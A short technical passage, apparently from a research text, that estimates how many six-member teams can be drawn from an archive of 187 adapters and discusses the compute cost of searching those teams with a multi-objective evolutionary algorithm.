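An archive of 187 adapters allows about 64 billion different teams of six, not counting role assignments. An MOEA could search them by treating each team as a candidate and scoring the team's behavior on each objective, starting from a population of uniform teams. Each evaluation would then require simulating the agents working together, which takes far more compute than scoring one adapter's answers.
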